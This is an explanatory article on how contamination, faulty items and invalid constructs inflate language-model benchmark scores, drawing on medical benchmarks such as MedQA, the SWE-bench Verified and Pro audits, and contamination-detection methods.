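# How flawed benchmarks overstate what language models can do, and how to report performance reliably

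## What a benchmark score is and what it is taken to show

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Researchers use benchmarks to compare language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In medicine, many of the tasks come from exams. On the best-known medical benchmark, built from questions for the United States licensing exam, the strongest models answer about 95% of questions correctly, while a human candidate needs about 60% to pass. Yet in a randomised trial led from the University of Oxford, people who consulted a language model about a described illness made no better decisions about what to do than people who didn't use one.

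Both results can be true. A benchmark score is the percentage of correct answers on one set of questions. Drawing a conclusion about patients from that score takes several inferences, and each can fail for different reasons.

### How a score is made

Each task in a benchmark is called an item. One item in the licensing-exam benchmark, MedQA, describes a 27-year-old man who comes to urgent care after three days of painful urination. He uses condoms with his girlfriend, but when asked about travel he admits to unprotected sex on a trip to Cancun. His urine contains white blood cells, and a culture grows nothing. The question is what most likely causes his symptoms, and the options are chlamydia, lupus, tuberculosis and the bacterium behind syphilis. The answer key, which lists the answers the benchmark counts as correct, gives chlamydia. Test writers call a short written patient case like this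 a vignette.

To score a model on the item, a researcher sends it the text together with a prompt, the instruction that frames the question. The prompt in *Counteraction-Aware Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation for General Capability Recovery with Domain Preservation* (2026), a paper on training methods that uses MedQA as a check, requires the model to finish with the words "Final answer" and a letter. A program then picks out the letter and compares it with the key. A match earns one point and anything else earns nothing. The score, or accuracy, is the average over all $N$ items:

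$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[\hat{a}_i = a_i]$$

Here $a_i$ is the key's answer to item $i$, $\hat{a}_i$ is the letter from the model's reply, and the term in the sum is 1 when the two match and 0 otherwise. MedQA's English test set has 1,273 items, so a score of 94.7% means 1,205 right answers and 68 wrong ones. The average weights every item equally, so missing a heart attack would lower the score as much as missing a detail of embryology.

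In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that 81.3% relied at least partly on this kind of exact matching. Exact matching doesn't work for free-text answers, because a correct diagnosis, for example, can be worded in many ways. For those answers, some researchers use an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's answers.

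The same model can get different scores on the same questions, depending on how it is prompted. *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Answering and Explaining Challenging Medical Questions* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2024) reports that one fixed version of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, scored 78.6% on MedQA when asked for the answer straight away and 82.6% when asked to reason step by step first. *From Medprompt to o1* (Nori, Usuyama and colleagues, 2024) lists a later version, GPT-4 Turbo, at 90.2% with a procedure called Medprompt. Medprompt shows the model similar solved questions, has it write out its reasoning, repeats each question with the options shuffled, and takes a majority vote. Some of the gap between 78.6% and 90.2% may come from the change of version, but a score labeled only "GPT-4 on MedQA" could be any of these three.

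### From a score to a claim about patients

People use a model's score on those 1,273 questions as evidence of a broader ability. Bean and colleagues describe a benchmark as a task and a metric that together stand in for some phenomenon. In GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is answering word problems, and the metric is exact match. *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues, 2025) compares this with psychological testing, where a psychologist uses an IQ score to infer something about intelligence, which nobody can observe directly.

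People who see a medical model's benchmark score usually guess first that the model would do about as well on new questions of the same kind. They then infer that it has a general ability, such as medical knowledge or diagnostic reasoning, and from that ability they infer that it is fit for a job, such as advising patients.

A benchmark score may not even predict how a model will do on new questions of the same kind, because the model may have already seen the test questions. MedQA's questions were freely available online before they became a benchmark. A model trained on the question about the man from Cancun may simply recall the answer. Contamination is the presence of benchmark items, or close equivalents, in a model's training data or in material it can look up during the test. Researchers call it soft contamination when the equivalent has the same meaning as the test item but different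 wording.

Test makers can guard against this with a held-out set, items kept private so that nobody can train a model on them. They can also use questions that appeared after a model's training cutoff, the date when its developer stopped collecting training data. Nori and colleagues tested OpenAI's o1-preview on the Japanese licensing exam of February 2024, which came after the model's cutoff. The model answered 98.2% of 275 questions correctly, so a very high exam score doesn't always mean that the model was trained on the exam.

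Faulty items and faulty scoring also distort the result. The options may give the answer away. Lupus, tuberculosis and syphilis all fit the man in the vignette poorly, so a model could reach chlamydia by elimination even if it couldn't name it unprompted. An LLM judge may be too lenient. A wrong answer key, however, can lower the score by marking correct answers as mistakes.

A benchmark score also depends partly on luck, because the items are a sample of the questions that the test makers could have used, and another sample would give a somewhat different score. A confidence interval is a range expressing how far a score could differ through the chance selection of items or, in a trial, of participants. *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) reports a 95% interval of 93.3% to 95.8% for the best MedQA score in the study, which was 94.7%. Bean and colleagues found uncertainty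 estimates or statistical tests in only 16.0% of the benchmark papers they reviewed. Luck has a larger effect, and raises the published score, when a developer tries five prompts and reports only the best result.

Score inflation is the amount by which a reported score exceeds what the model would achieve on new items of the same kind. Even without inflation, the test may measure the wrong thing. Construct validity is the degree to which a score is evidence about the ability that people say it measures, and a medical licensing exam can have it for doctors but not for language models. Alaa and colleagues note that examiners refined the licensing exam over decades by observing human candidates, and they see no compelling reason to assume that it serves the same purpose for a language model. A person who can answer hard questions about infections has usually learned a great deal else, and it's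 not obvious that a model has.

The last inference, from ability to usefulness, also depends on the person using the model. In the vignette, somebody has already taken the history, examined the man and tested his urine. A real patient typing to a chatbot might mention the pain and leave out Cancun. He may also care less about the diagnosis than about the disposition, which is the recommended course of action, from self-care to calling an ambulance. A model could often recommend less urgent care than a case requires, which is called under-triage, and still score well on questions that test only diagnosis. Even sound advice helps only if the patient understands it and acts on it.

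A test itself can have three kinds of fault, sometimes all at once, and each needs a different repair. A contaminated test has items that the model has seen before. A weak test has poor items or poor grading. An invalid test measures the wrong thing. Writing new questions deals with contamination, but careless grading has to be fixed separately, for example by correcting the answer key. Even with new questions and a perfect key, a benchmark is invalid if it measures exam skill when the buyer wants a system that can question a frightened patient.

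### Four medical benchmarks

Alaa and colleagues examined the test data behind the 100 most cited papers on medical language models over five years. About 60% of the studies used public benchmarks built from medical exams, and MedQA was the most common.

**MedQA-USMLE.** Jin, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *What Disease does this Patient Have?*, assembled MedQA from real and mock medical licensing exams in the United States, mainland China and Taiwan. The American part, MedQA-USMLE, is named after the United States Medical Licensing Examination and has 12,723 questions, 1,273 of them in the test set. The team deleted one wrong option at random from each American question, leaving four. Of the 100 American questions they sampled, 98 were patient cases.

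*MedMCQA* (Pal, Umapathi and Sankarasubbu, 2022) collects about 193,000 questions from the exams that Indian doctors take to enter postgraduate training, and from mock versions of them. The questions cover 21 subjects and average about 13 words, compared with 117 for MedQA, so they test recall of single facts more than MedQA's do. The answers to the official test set are not public, so Nananukul and Kejriwal used 1,000 questions from the validation set, a separate portion whose answers are public.

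*PubMedQA* (Jin, Dhingra and colleagues, 2019) draws its questions from research papers whose titles are questions, such as whether taking statins before heart bypass surgery reduces atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat) afterwards. The model gets the paper's abstract without the conclusion and must answer yes, no or maybe. *Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge* (2022) classes this as a closed-domain task because the answer has to come from the supplied text, whereas MedQA and MedMCQA supply none. A program that always answered yes would score 55.2%.

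**MedBullets.** Chen and colleagues gathered 308 practice questions that a study site had posted on X between April 2022 and December 2023. The questions imitate Steps 2 and 3 of the American exam, the more clinical parts, and none of them appears in MedQA. GPT-4 scored 66.2% on the four-option version, over 12 points below its MedQA result. MedQA also includes the more textbook-based Step 1 questions, but these don't explain the gap, because GPT-4 did slightly worse on them than on MedQA's Step 2 and 3 questions. All fourteen models that Nananukul and Kejriwal tested in 2026 also did worse on MedBullets than on MedQA, by 5.5 to 16.2 points. The newer questions may be harder, or the older ones may be more familiar to the models, and the gap alone doesn't show which.

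### How the scores have moved

Nananukul and Kejriwal set their own results beside earlier ones and beside human reference points. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| | MedQA-USMLE | MedMCQA | PubMedQA | MedBullets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best fine-tuned models, 2022 | 50.3 | 52.9 | 78.2 | – |
| Codex, 2022 | 60.2 | 59.7 | 78.2 | – |
| GPT-4, 2023 | 86.1 | 73.7 | 81.2 | – |
| Best of fourteen models, 2026 | 94.7 | 83.8 | 81.6 | 89.1 |
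| Human pass mark | 60.0 | 50.0 | – | – |
| Human expert | 87.0 | 90.0 | 78.0 | – |

MedQA looked very hard at first. The best system its makers tried in 2020 scored 36.7%, where guessing gives 25%. By 2022 the best fine-tuned model (one with extra training on the task) had reached 50.3%. In *Can large language models reason about medical questions?*, Liévin, Hother and colleagues (2022) then got past the pass mark with Codex, an OpenAI model with extra training on computer code. Codex scored 60.2% when they took the majority vote of 100 answers to each question, but 56.2% with only one answer per question. A year later GPT-4 was within a point of the expert figure. In November 2026 Nananukul and Kejriwal reported 94.7% for two models, Qwen 3.7 Plus and GPT-5.6 Luna.

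That is the best score in their study but not the record. Nori and colleagues had already measured 96.0% for o1-preview in 2024, with a simple prompt, and *The Value of System 1 Models in Medicine* (2026) still lists 96% as the reference result for general language models. Top scores on MedMCQA have also barely changed, with 83.9% for o1-preview in 2024 and 83.8% for the best of the fourteen in 2026. Most of the improvement on these benchmarks had therefore happened by late 2024. With scores this high, MedQA can do little to distinguish between leading models, even if they have since improved in other ways.

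The human figures also call for some caution. Jin, Pan and colleagues chose not to give a human score for MedQA because the best students get nearly full marks while weak ones fail. The 87% in the table comes from Liévin and colleagues, and it can only be a rough marker when candidates' scores vary so widely. The 90% for MedMCQA is an average for merit candidates, who are not typical doctors.

The best score on PubMedQA rose by only 3.4 points between 2022 and 2026, while the best score on MedQA rose by 34.5. The best PubMedQA result in 2023 was already about as high as that of the best of the fourteen models in 2026, although sources differ on which model achieved it. The table gives GPT-4 81.2% in 2023, while an appendix by Liévin and colleagues gives GPT-4 77.4% and Med-PaLM 2, a medical model from Google, 81.8%. Scores may have stalled partly because the answer key is debatable. The human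 score of 78.0% comes from a single annotator, who read the same abstracts, also without their conclusions, and disagreed with the final key on more than a fifth of the questions. If careful readers differ that often over whether a finding amounts to "yes" or "maybe", a score in the low eighties may already be close to the benchmark's practical maximum.

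## How test questions enter training data and how much they raise scores

How far contamination inflates a score depends on how many of the items are familiar to the model and how much the familiarity helps. Suppose a model would answer a share $a$ of new questions correctly. If a share $c$ of the benchmark's items are familiar, and the model's accuracy on those is higher by $g$, the reported score is

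$$(1-c)\,a + c\,(a+g) = a + c\,g$$

so the inflation is $c \times g$. A model that would get 80% of new questions right, with 10% of the items familiar and a gain of 15 points on those, scores 81.5%. The gain can't exceed $1-a$, because no score goes above 100%. A model that would get 95% on new MedQA-style questions could therefore gain at most 5 points, even if it had trained on the whole test.

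Outsiders can rarely apply this formula to a commercial model because most developers keep their training data private. Researchers have instead searched the few open training sets for test items to roughly estimate $c$, and have deliberately contaminated models to measure $g$.

### From the test to the training set

The simplest way for test questions to enter training data is as verbatim copies. Developers gather training text by copying web pages in bulk, and benchmarks are on the web. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* that people repost MedQA and MedMCQA on exam-preparation sites, forums, code repositories and social media. Some models can reproduce such copies almost perfectly. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes a base model, which has been through only the first and longest stage of training, on general text. Given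 only one problem from a coding benchmark, the model wrote a solution and then reproduced the next four problems in the benchmark's order, including their reference solutions and the misspelling "examble".

Copies of test questions also get into post-training, the later stages in which developers train a model on chosen tasks and examples. Olmo 3's developers publish its training data, so researchers can search it for copies. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) found exact copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, in the data for the model's last training stage. Olmo 3's ZebraLogic score rose from 28.4% to 32.9% during that stage. The Olmo team has since fixed the error.

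A model can also learn the answer from text that never quotes the question. For example, a student might post on a forum that a friend came back from Mexico with burning pain and a negative culture, and ask why the answer is chlamydia. That post gives away the answer to the MedQA question about the man who traveled to Cancun. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) counts such discussions as contamination, along with fragments of solutions. Translations can also give away answers. In *Data Contamination Can Cross Language Barriers* (2024), models trained further on translated versions of English benchmarks did better on the English originals.

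Synthetic data is another route. Developers now use language models to write training examples, often by rewording existing material many times. If developers start from questions modelled on a benchmark, some of the output will be close to the test items, even if nobody meant to copy them. *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (2024) covers all of these routes by defining contamination as any leak that gives a signal about the correct answer to at least one test item.

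Developers try to remove test items from training data, usually by searching for matching text. GPT-3's developers searched for runs of 13 matching words, and GPT-4's searched for 50 matching characters. The forum post about the friend from Mexico contains no such match, so it stays in the training data. Searching for much shorter matches would catch more rewordings, but it would also remove ordinary medical text, because phrases like "painful urination" are common. A translation may share no words with the original. *LeakScale* (2026) cites earlier work in which paraphrases and translations got past this kind of filter.

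Spiesberger and colleagues collected semantic duplicates, which are training examples that teach a model how to solve a test item without matching its wording, and found that published filters missed most of them. The GPT-4 check removed 6.5% of the duplicates for CodeForces, a set of competitive programming problems, and 0.3% of those for MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises. All the filters together removed 10.9% for CodeForces and 0.6% for MBPP.

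### Answers found during the test

Cleaning the training data doesn't help if the model can look up the answer during the test. Wang and colleagues studied this in deep research agents, language models that search the web over many steps before answering. They ran Tongyi Deep Research, an agent from Alibaba, on six medical benchmarks and recorded every page it opened. The agent's accuracy was usually far higher when it found a page with both the question and the answer. Finding only a link to a site that hosts benchmarks, or a page with the question but no answer, didn't consistently help.

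The worst case was MedMCQA, from which the team had dropped the shorter half of the questions. For 507 of the 2,089 questions, the agent found a page with the answer, so $c$ is 24.3%. From the team's counts, it got 94.9% of those questions right and 84.7% of the others. That makes $g$ 10.2 points and the inflation about 2.5 points.

This calculation assumes that the leaked questions were as hard as the rest, but nobody knows whether they were. The agent scored 72.5% on MedMCQA without web search. If it would also have scored only 72.5% on the leaked questions, the inflation would be 5.4 points. Web search raised its score by 14.9 points in all, so most of that gain probably came from legitimate research.

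On MedQA, the same agent found answers to 34 of 1,273 questions, which inflated its score by less than 0.2 points. The paper's headline figure, inflation of up to 4%, is based on 149 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a hard benchmark. It seems to be the gap between the agent's score on all 149 questions (24.8%) and its score on the 77 where no suspicious link turned up (20.8%). The agent found an actual answer for only three of the 149, so 4% is probably too high.

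Google's Gemini Deep Research agent opened pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of the first 100 MedQA questions. It scored 99% with web search and 97% without, so the leaks could have raised its score only slightly. (The 97% may itself be partly due to contaminated training data.) The agent Valyu had no leaks on MedQA, perhaps because it searches curated sources such as PubMed, the database of medical papers. On PubMedQA, whose questions come from those papers, its leakage rate was 78%.

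Looking things up is reasonable when treating a real patient, but the answer to that patient's case won't be on a flashcard site, as the answer to a test question may be.

### How many copies it takes

To measure $g$ properly, researchers have to control what goes into the training data. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) trained small language models from scratch and scattered questions from seven multiple-choice benchmarks through the training text. Some questions appeared 4 times, others 12 times, and others up to 144 times. The team left out 10,000 questions for comparison. Each model trained on about 20 tokens (word fragments) per parameter, a rule of thumb called Chinchilla scaling. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and their count is the usual measure of its size. The table gives the percentage of correct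 answers.

| Parameters | Not in training data | 4 copies | 12 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2 | 48.1 | 56.9 | 96.5 |
| 350 million | 44.7 | 55.7 | 69.9 | 95.5 |
| 774 million | 49.2 | 64.8 | 81.3 | 96.1 |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1 | 67.6 | 82.3 | 95.4 |

Including 12 copies of each test question in the training data raised the largest model's score on those questions by 30 points. By the formula, its benchmark score would be inflated by 3 points if a tenth of the questions had leaked that often, and by 30 if all of them had. Four copies raised the bigger models' scores much more than the smallest model's.

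Those were multiple-choice questions, where a model only has to prefer the right option slightly over the others. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) studied contamination when a model must write out a full solution. They used MATH, a benchmark whose test set has 5,000 competition problems, and mixed between 0 and 3,162 copies of that test set into ordinary web text. They trained a separate model for each combination of number of copies and model size, which ranged from 34 million to 344 million parameters.

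Models trained on 10 or fewer copies of the MATH test set scored about as badly as uncontaminated ones. At around 100 copies, scores jumped to near the maximum. That is heavy contamination, since the test set is about 1.4 million tokens long and 100 copies made up roughly 2% of the largest model's training text.

The models had memorized solutions and learned no mathematics. When the team reworded the problems but kept the numbers, or kept the wording but changed the numbers, accuracy fell to 0.04% or less. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks each next token, and raising it from 0 to 1 cut the scores of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40. Scores fell most on problems with long solutions, because one wrong token can throw off everything after it. If a model had a 99% chance of reproducing each memorized token, it would complete a 100-token solution 37% of the time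 and a 400-token solution only 2% of the time.

A single copy did have an effect, just not on the score. Schaeffer and colleagues also measured loss, which is how badly a model predicts the text of the reference solutions. They fitted it with a standard scaling law,

$$\mathcal{L}(C,R) = E(R) + C_0(R)\, C^{-\alpha(R)}$$

where $C$ is the computing power spent on training and $R$ is the number of copies. $E$ is the floor that the loss would approach with unlimited computing power, while $C_0$ and $\alpha$ set how fast it gets there. Without contamination the floor was 3.594. Almost every model that trained on even one copy got below it. On this measure one copy was worth more than unlimited computing power, though it didn't produce correct answers.

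These models were tiny by current standards and could solve almost none of the problems without contamination, so they could score only by memorizing. The experiment therefore can't show how a leaked test affects a model that can already do the mathematics.

### How further training wears the effect away

Most recent models train on far more text than the Chinchilla rule suggests, which greatly reduces the effect of contamination on their scores. Bordt and colleagues put test questions into an early part of one model's training and then continued with clean text. After five times the Chinchilla amount of clean text, the model did no better on those questions than on new ones, even when it had trained on the test questions 144 times.

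They repeated the test on OLMo-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family as Olmo 3. Inserting four benchmarks into the training data, four times each, raised its accuracy by 17 points on average. After 13% of the remaining training, 87% of that gain had disappeared. The model kept about 2 points on two of the benchmarks and was no longer measurably better than the clean version on the other two.

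Part of the explanation is weight decay, a routine step in which training shrinks every parameter slightly at each update. An update made at step $s$ survives to a later step $t$ only in the proportion

$$(1-\lambda\gamma_{s+1})\,(1-\lambda\gamma_{s+2})\cdots(1-\lambda\gamma_{t})$$

where $\gamma_i$ is the learning rate (the size of the update) at step $i$ and $\lambda$ is the strength of the decay. Over a long run this product approaches zero. Bordt and colleagues estimate that OLMo-7B has probably forgotten the data from the first 40% of its training, and Meta's much larger Llama 3 405B the data from the first 10%. In their experiments the models forgot even faster than the formula implies. Fresh text matters as well: when the team kept cycling through the same 100 million tokens, the forgetting stopped before it was complete.

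A leaked test can raise a score by 30 points in one experiment and not at all in another. *The Contamination Paradox* attributes this to whether the model memorizes the test, which happens if it has enough parameters and if memorizing noticeably reduces its overall training loss. The size of that reduction depends on the test's share of the training text. One copy of 10,000 questions made up about 0.003% of the training text for Bordt and colleagues' 774-million-parameter model. In a run of 15 trillion tokens, the reported figure for one version of Llama 3, the share would be about a thousand times smaller.

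Large models can still remember test questions from their training data. A popular benchmark appears on the web in many copies, so the number of copies a model sees grows with its training set. Post-training comes last, so the model sees little new text afterward that could make it forget questions leaked at that stage. The base model that reproduced the misspelling "examble" clearly hadn't forgotten its test set.

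### Training on near-copies

None of these experiments tested paraphrases in the training data, which are the hardest kind of leak to filter out. Spiesberger and colleagues first checked how common they are by searching a 1% sample of Olmo 3's pretraining text and all of its post-training data with a program that ranks texts by similarity of meaning. They then used a language model to judge whether the closest matches were true duplicates. They found at least one duplicate for 76% of the CodeForces problems and for every MBPP problem.

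The MBPP result is less alarming than it sounds. One exercise is to flatten a nested list, and any large collection of Python code will include a solution. The team also counted a training example as a duplicate if it posed a more general version of the test problem, a standard broad enough to include ordinary teaching material. The CodeForces figure is more worrying because those problems are harder and more distinctive. It is also likely to be an underestimate, since the team searched only a small part of the pretraining text.

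Next they trained Olmo 3 on duplicates of half of a benchmark and tested it on both halves. The clearest result came from MuSR, a set of murder mysteries that a program generates from logical outlines. The team made duplicates by generating new stories from the same outlines. Accuracy rose from 66% to about 86% on the half with duplicates, and by just as much on the half without. It didn't change on a different set of detective puzzles. They call this shallow generalization, because the model got better at the benchmark as a whole but not at related tasks. The evidence that the gains don't extend to related tasks is weak, though, since Olmo 3 scored close to chance on the detective puzzles and might have failed to improve for that reason alone.

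Results differed on other benchmarks. Training on reworded logic puzzles barely raised scores on ZebraLogic, and training on the most heavily altered ones lowered them. On MBPP, duplicates added 9 points on the half they matched, but they also added 7 points on the other half and 12 on HumanEval, a separate coding benchmark, which looks like ordinary learning.

In a last experiment, the team mixed MuSR duplicates into general training data for three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. For each duplicated item, they used about 4 duplicates per 10,000 training examples, the rate they had estimated from the MBPP search. On items without duplicates, the contaminated models scored 10 to 11 points higher than clean ones. For Olmo 3, part of the gap arose because the clean model got worse during training. The rate was realistic for each item, but the team duplicated 125 items at once, so murder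 mysteries made up 5% of the training data. Few real training sets contain that much material resembling one benchmark, unless the developer is targeting it.

The MuSR results also show a limit of the formula. To estimate $g$, a researcher usually compares familiar items with unfamiliar ones from the same benchmark. On MuSR that comparison would give zero, because both halves rose together by about 20 points. The model would do better on new murder mysteries of the same type, so strictly speaking the gain isn't score inflation. But the score overstates the model's general reasoning ability. This is a problem of construct validity, and new questions in the same format wouldn't reveal it.

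### A fresh copy of an old test

The most direct way to check for ordinary score inflation is to test models on new questions. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) created GSM1k, a new version of the school arithmetic test GSM8K. Human writers wrote its 1,205 problems without help from language models and matched them to the originals in number of steps and size of answers. When other people tried to pick the one new problem out of five, they succeeded 22% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. People also solved slightly more of the new problems than the old ones in 15 minutes, so the new test was no harder.

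Some models scored up to 8% lower on the new test than on GSM8K. The Phi and Mistral families scored lower at almost every model size. Models with larger drops tended to assign a higher probability to the exact text of GSM8K, which suggests that they had partly memorized it. The scores of the leading models of the time, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, dropped little or not at all.

That could mean that the leading developers filtered their data better, or that their models were good enough not to need the memorized answers. Zhang and colleagues lean toward the second explanation, because Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family without a drop, and the company seems unlikely to have filtered the data for that model alone. The formula also supports the second explanation, because $g$ has to be small where $a$ is already close to 100%. Even the models with large drops could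 still do arithmetic; Phi-2, for example, lost 6% but solved more than half of the new problems.

GSM1k is now history. Its results come from mid-2024, and school arithmetic no longer challenges leading models.

### SWE-bench Verified

The best-documented recent case is SWE-bench, a software engineering benchmark released in 2023 that takes its tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. A model gets a description of a bug or a missing feature, along with the code as it stood at the time, and has to write a fix. It passes if its code satisfies hidden tests, which check that the problem is fixed and that the rest of the software still works. Many tasks turned out to be unfair, so OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 of them and published the 500 best in August 2024 as SWE-bench Verified. The scores informed safety decisions as well as marketing. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) ties the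 ability to complete software tasks to a risk level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for dangerous capabilities.

On February 23, 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and urged other developers to do the same. Top scores had risen slowly, from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and the company wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model couldn't solve reliably in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the hidden tests required details that the description didn't, such as a particular function name. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description never mentioned.

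The 59.4% applies only to the tasks that o3 found hardest, although people sometimes quote it as if it applied to the whole benchmark. It comes to about 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16%, so a model that worked only from the descriptions would struggle to score much above 84%.

The evidence of contamination came from the same seemingly impossible tasks, 31 of which GPT-5.2 solved. One required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description didn't ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the detail that this parameter was introduced around version 4.1 of the software, and the model used that detail to guess what the hidden tests would check. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns. Each of the three reproduced the original fix, or exact details of the task description, for some tasks,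 and Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word.

This shows that the models had trained on at least some of the solutions, but not how many points that added to their scores, and OpenAI gives no estimate. Unfair tests can increase the advantage of such training, because they lower the score of a model that has only the description, while a model that has memorized the original fix can pass. As leading models came close to solving every task that could be solved fairly, memorized fixes could account for more of the differences between their scores.

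OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, a newer benchmark with longer tasks. It had found contamination there too, but less often, and no model could reproduce a complete fix from memory. Within eight months, the best score on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation on July 8, 2026 (Hyrax, *SWE-Bench Pro Is Broken. So Is Your Procurement Logic*, 2026). OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. An automated review flagged 27.4%, and human engineers flagged 34.1%. In one task, the instructions specified one space, but the hidden test required two (The Decoder, *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*). A separate audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, classified 15% to 24% of the tasks as unsolvable.

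If 30% of the tasks are broken, the best model, which scored 80.3%, must have passed some of them. Some had tests so lax that an incomplete fix would pass. The model may have passed others by making a lucky guess or remembering the original code, and the score alone doesn't show how it passed. SWE-bench Pro was less contaminated than its predecessor, but that didn't make its tests any fairer. OpenAI hasn't named a replacement this time and has asked for new benchmarks that experienced developers write from scratch.

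## Detecting contamination, and what the medical evidence shows

Models from three companies reproduced original fixes from SWE-bench Verified, so OpenAI could be confident that parts of the benchmark had leaked. Audits rarely find such clear evidence. *A Comprehensive Survey of Contamination Detection Methods in Large Language Models* (2024) sorts detection methods by the access they need. Anyone who can chat with a model can ask it to complete a test question. Researchers who can also see the probability the model assigns to each token can run statistical tests. Usually only the developer can search the training data.

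Most of these methods estimate $c$, the share of familiar items, or only check whether it is above zero. They don't measure $g$, so a positive result doesn't show how many points the leak added to the score.

### Searching for copies

Searching the training data gives the most direct evidence of contamination. Text filters miss rewordings, as the Olmo 3 search showed, but looser searches raise false alarms. Xu, Wu and Ryu (2026), in *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision-Language Benchmarks*, compared the images in three medical benchmarks with 1.85 million figures from published papers, a collection that developers often use for training. On SLAKE, a set of questions about medical images, one image-matching program found a suspiciously close match for 19.8% of the images, and a stricter program found one for 4.2%. The team checked 20 flagged images by eye and found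 that at most one might have been a true copy, while the others matched scans of the same kind, taken from the same angle, but of different patients.

Outsiders can instead search the web for copies of test questions. *BenchMarker* (2026) describes a tool that searches for a question together with its answer, then has a language model decide whether any result contains the item almost word for word. Pages that only explain the relevant facts don't count. A match shows only that the model being tested could have trained on the item, because its developer may have filtered the page out. The search also can't find copies in private or synthetic training data.

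### Asking the model

In a completion test, a researcher gives the model the first half of an item and compares its continuation with the real second half. *MedFact* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2025) applied this test to nine models, using a benchmark of 2,116 Chinese medical texts. The team measured overlap with ROUGE-L, which is 1 when two texts match and near 0 when they share few words in the same order. No model scored above 0.144, which the team took as evidence that the models had not seen the texts. But the team had already used language models to paraphrase the texts, so even a model that had memorized the originals would have scored low. Their better argument is that the texts came from a company's unpublished material.

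If a model can reproduce the rest of a test question almost perfectly, that is strong evidence of contamination. Failure to do so is only weak evidence against it, because a model may have memorized the answer without being able to reproduce the question, and some developers train their models not to reproduce copyrighted text.

*Data Contamination Quiz* (Golchin and Surdeanu, 2023) gives the model an easier task, in which it only has to recognize the original item. Each question offers the original, three versions with some words replaced by synonyms, and "none of the provided options". A model that has memorized the item should pick the exact wording.

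Models also favor certain positions, such as option A, whatever the options contain. Golchin and Surdeanu therefore run the quiz once without any originals, to find the positions that the model picks less often than chance. They then put the originals in each of those positions in turn and keep the best result, $p_o$, as the upper estimate of contamination. The lower estimate corrects for chance:

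$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_e$ is how often the model picked that position when no original was in it. If a model picks option B 10% of the time without the originals and 40% of the time with them, the estimate ranges from 33% to 40%.

In *Polish Medical Visual Question Answering*, Pokrywka, Grzybowski and colleagues (2026) gave the quiz to five models, using questions from Polish specialist exams. On text-only questions, estimated contamination ranged from 0.03% to 16.7% for Gemma 4 31B and from 17.4% to 22.9% for GPT-5.4 nano. The team calls the contamination negligible, which is hard to reconcile with GPT-5.4 nano's lower estimate of 17.4%. They also advise caution because the quiz normally names a well-known dataset, and their exam collection isn't one. A model could also pick the examiner's wording without having seen it, because that wording may read better than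 a version full of substituted synonyms. Running the quiz on newly written exam questions would show how often that happens.

### Reading the probabilities

A model usually assigns higher probability to memorized text than to new text, so its loss on memorized text is lower. Several statistics use this difference to detect contamination. Min-K% averages the log-probabilities of only the least probable tokens, because a text the model has never seen should contain at least a few words to which it gives low probability. Min-K%++ also adjusts each token's score for how spread out the model's predictions were at that point. The zlib ratio compares the model's loss on the text with the text's size after ordinary file compression.

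These statistics can all mistake predictable writing for memorized writing. Licensing-exam questions follow a formula, so a model that has read thousands of them will predict a new one easily. Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, measured how well such statistics separate datasets a model trained on from those it didn't. They used AUC, the chance that a dataset from the training data gets a higher contamination score than one from outside it. Guessing gives an AUC of 50%, while plain loss reached 75.7%, Min-K% 78.5% and the zlib ratio 89.6%.

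Xu and colleagues showed how easily contamination tests can give false positives. They compared each medical model's Min-K%++ scores with the median of the other models, and also checked whether the same 25 questions were unusually easy for different models. Both tests seemed to show contamination on SLAKE. But when they added BLIP-2, an older general-purpose model that couldn't plausibly have been trained on medical benchmarks, both tests flagged it too.

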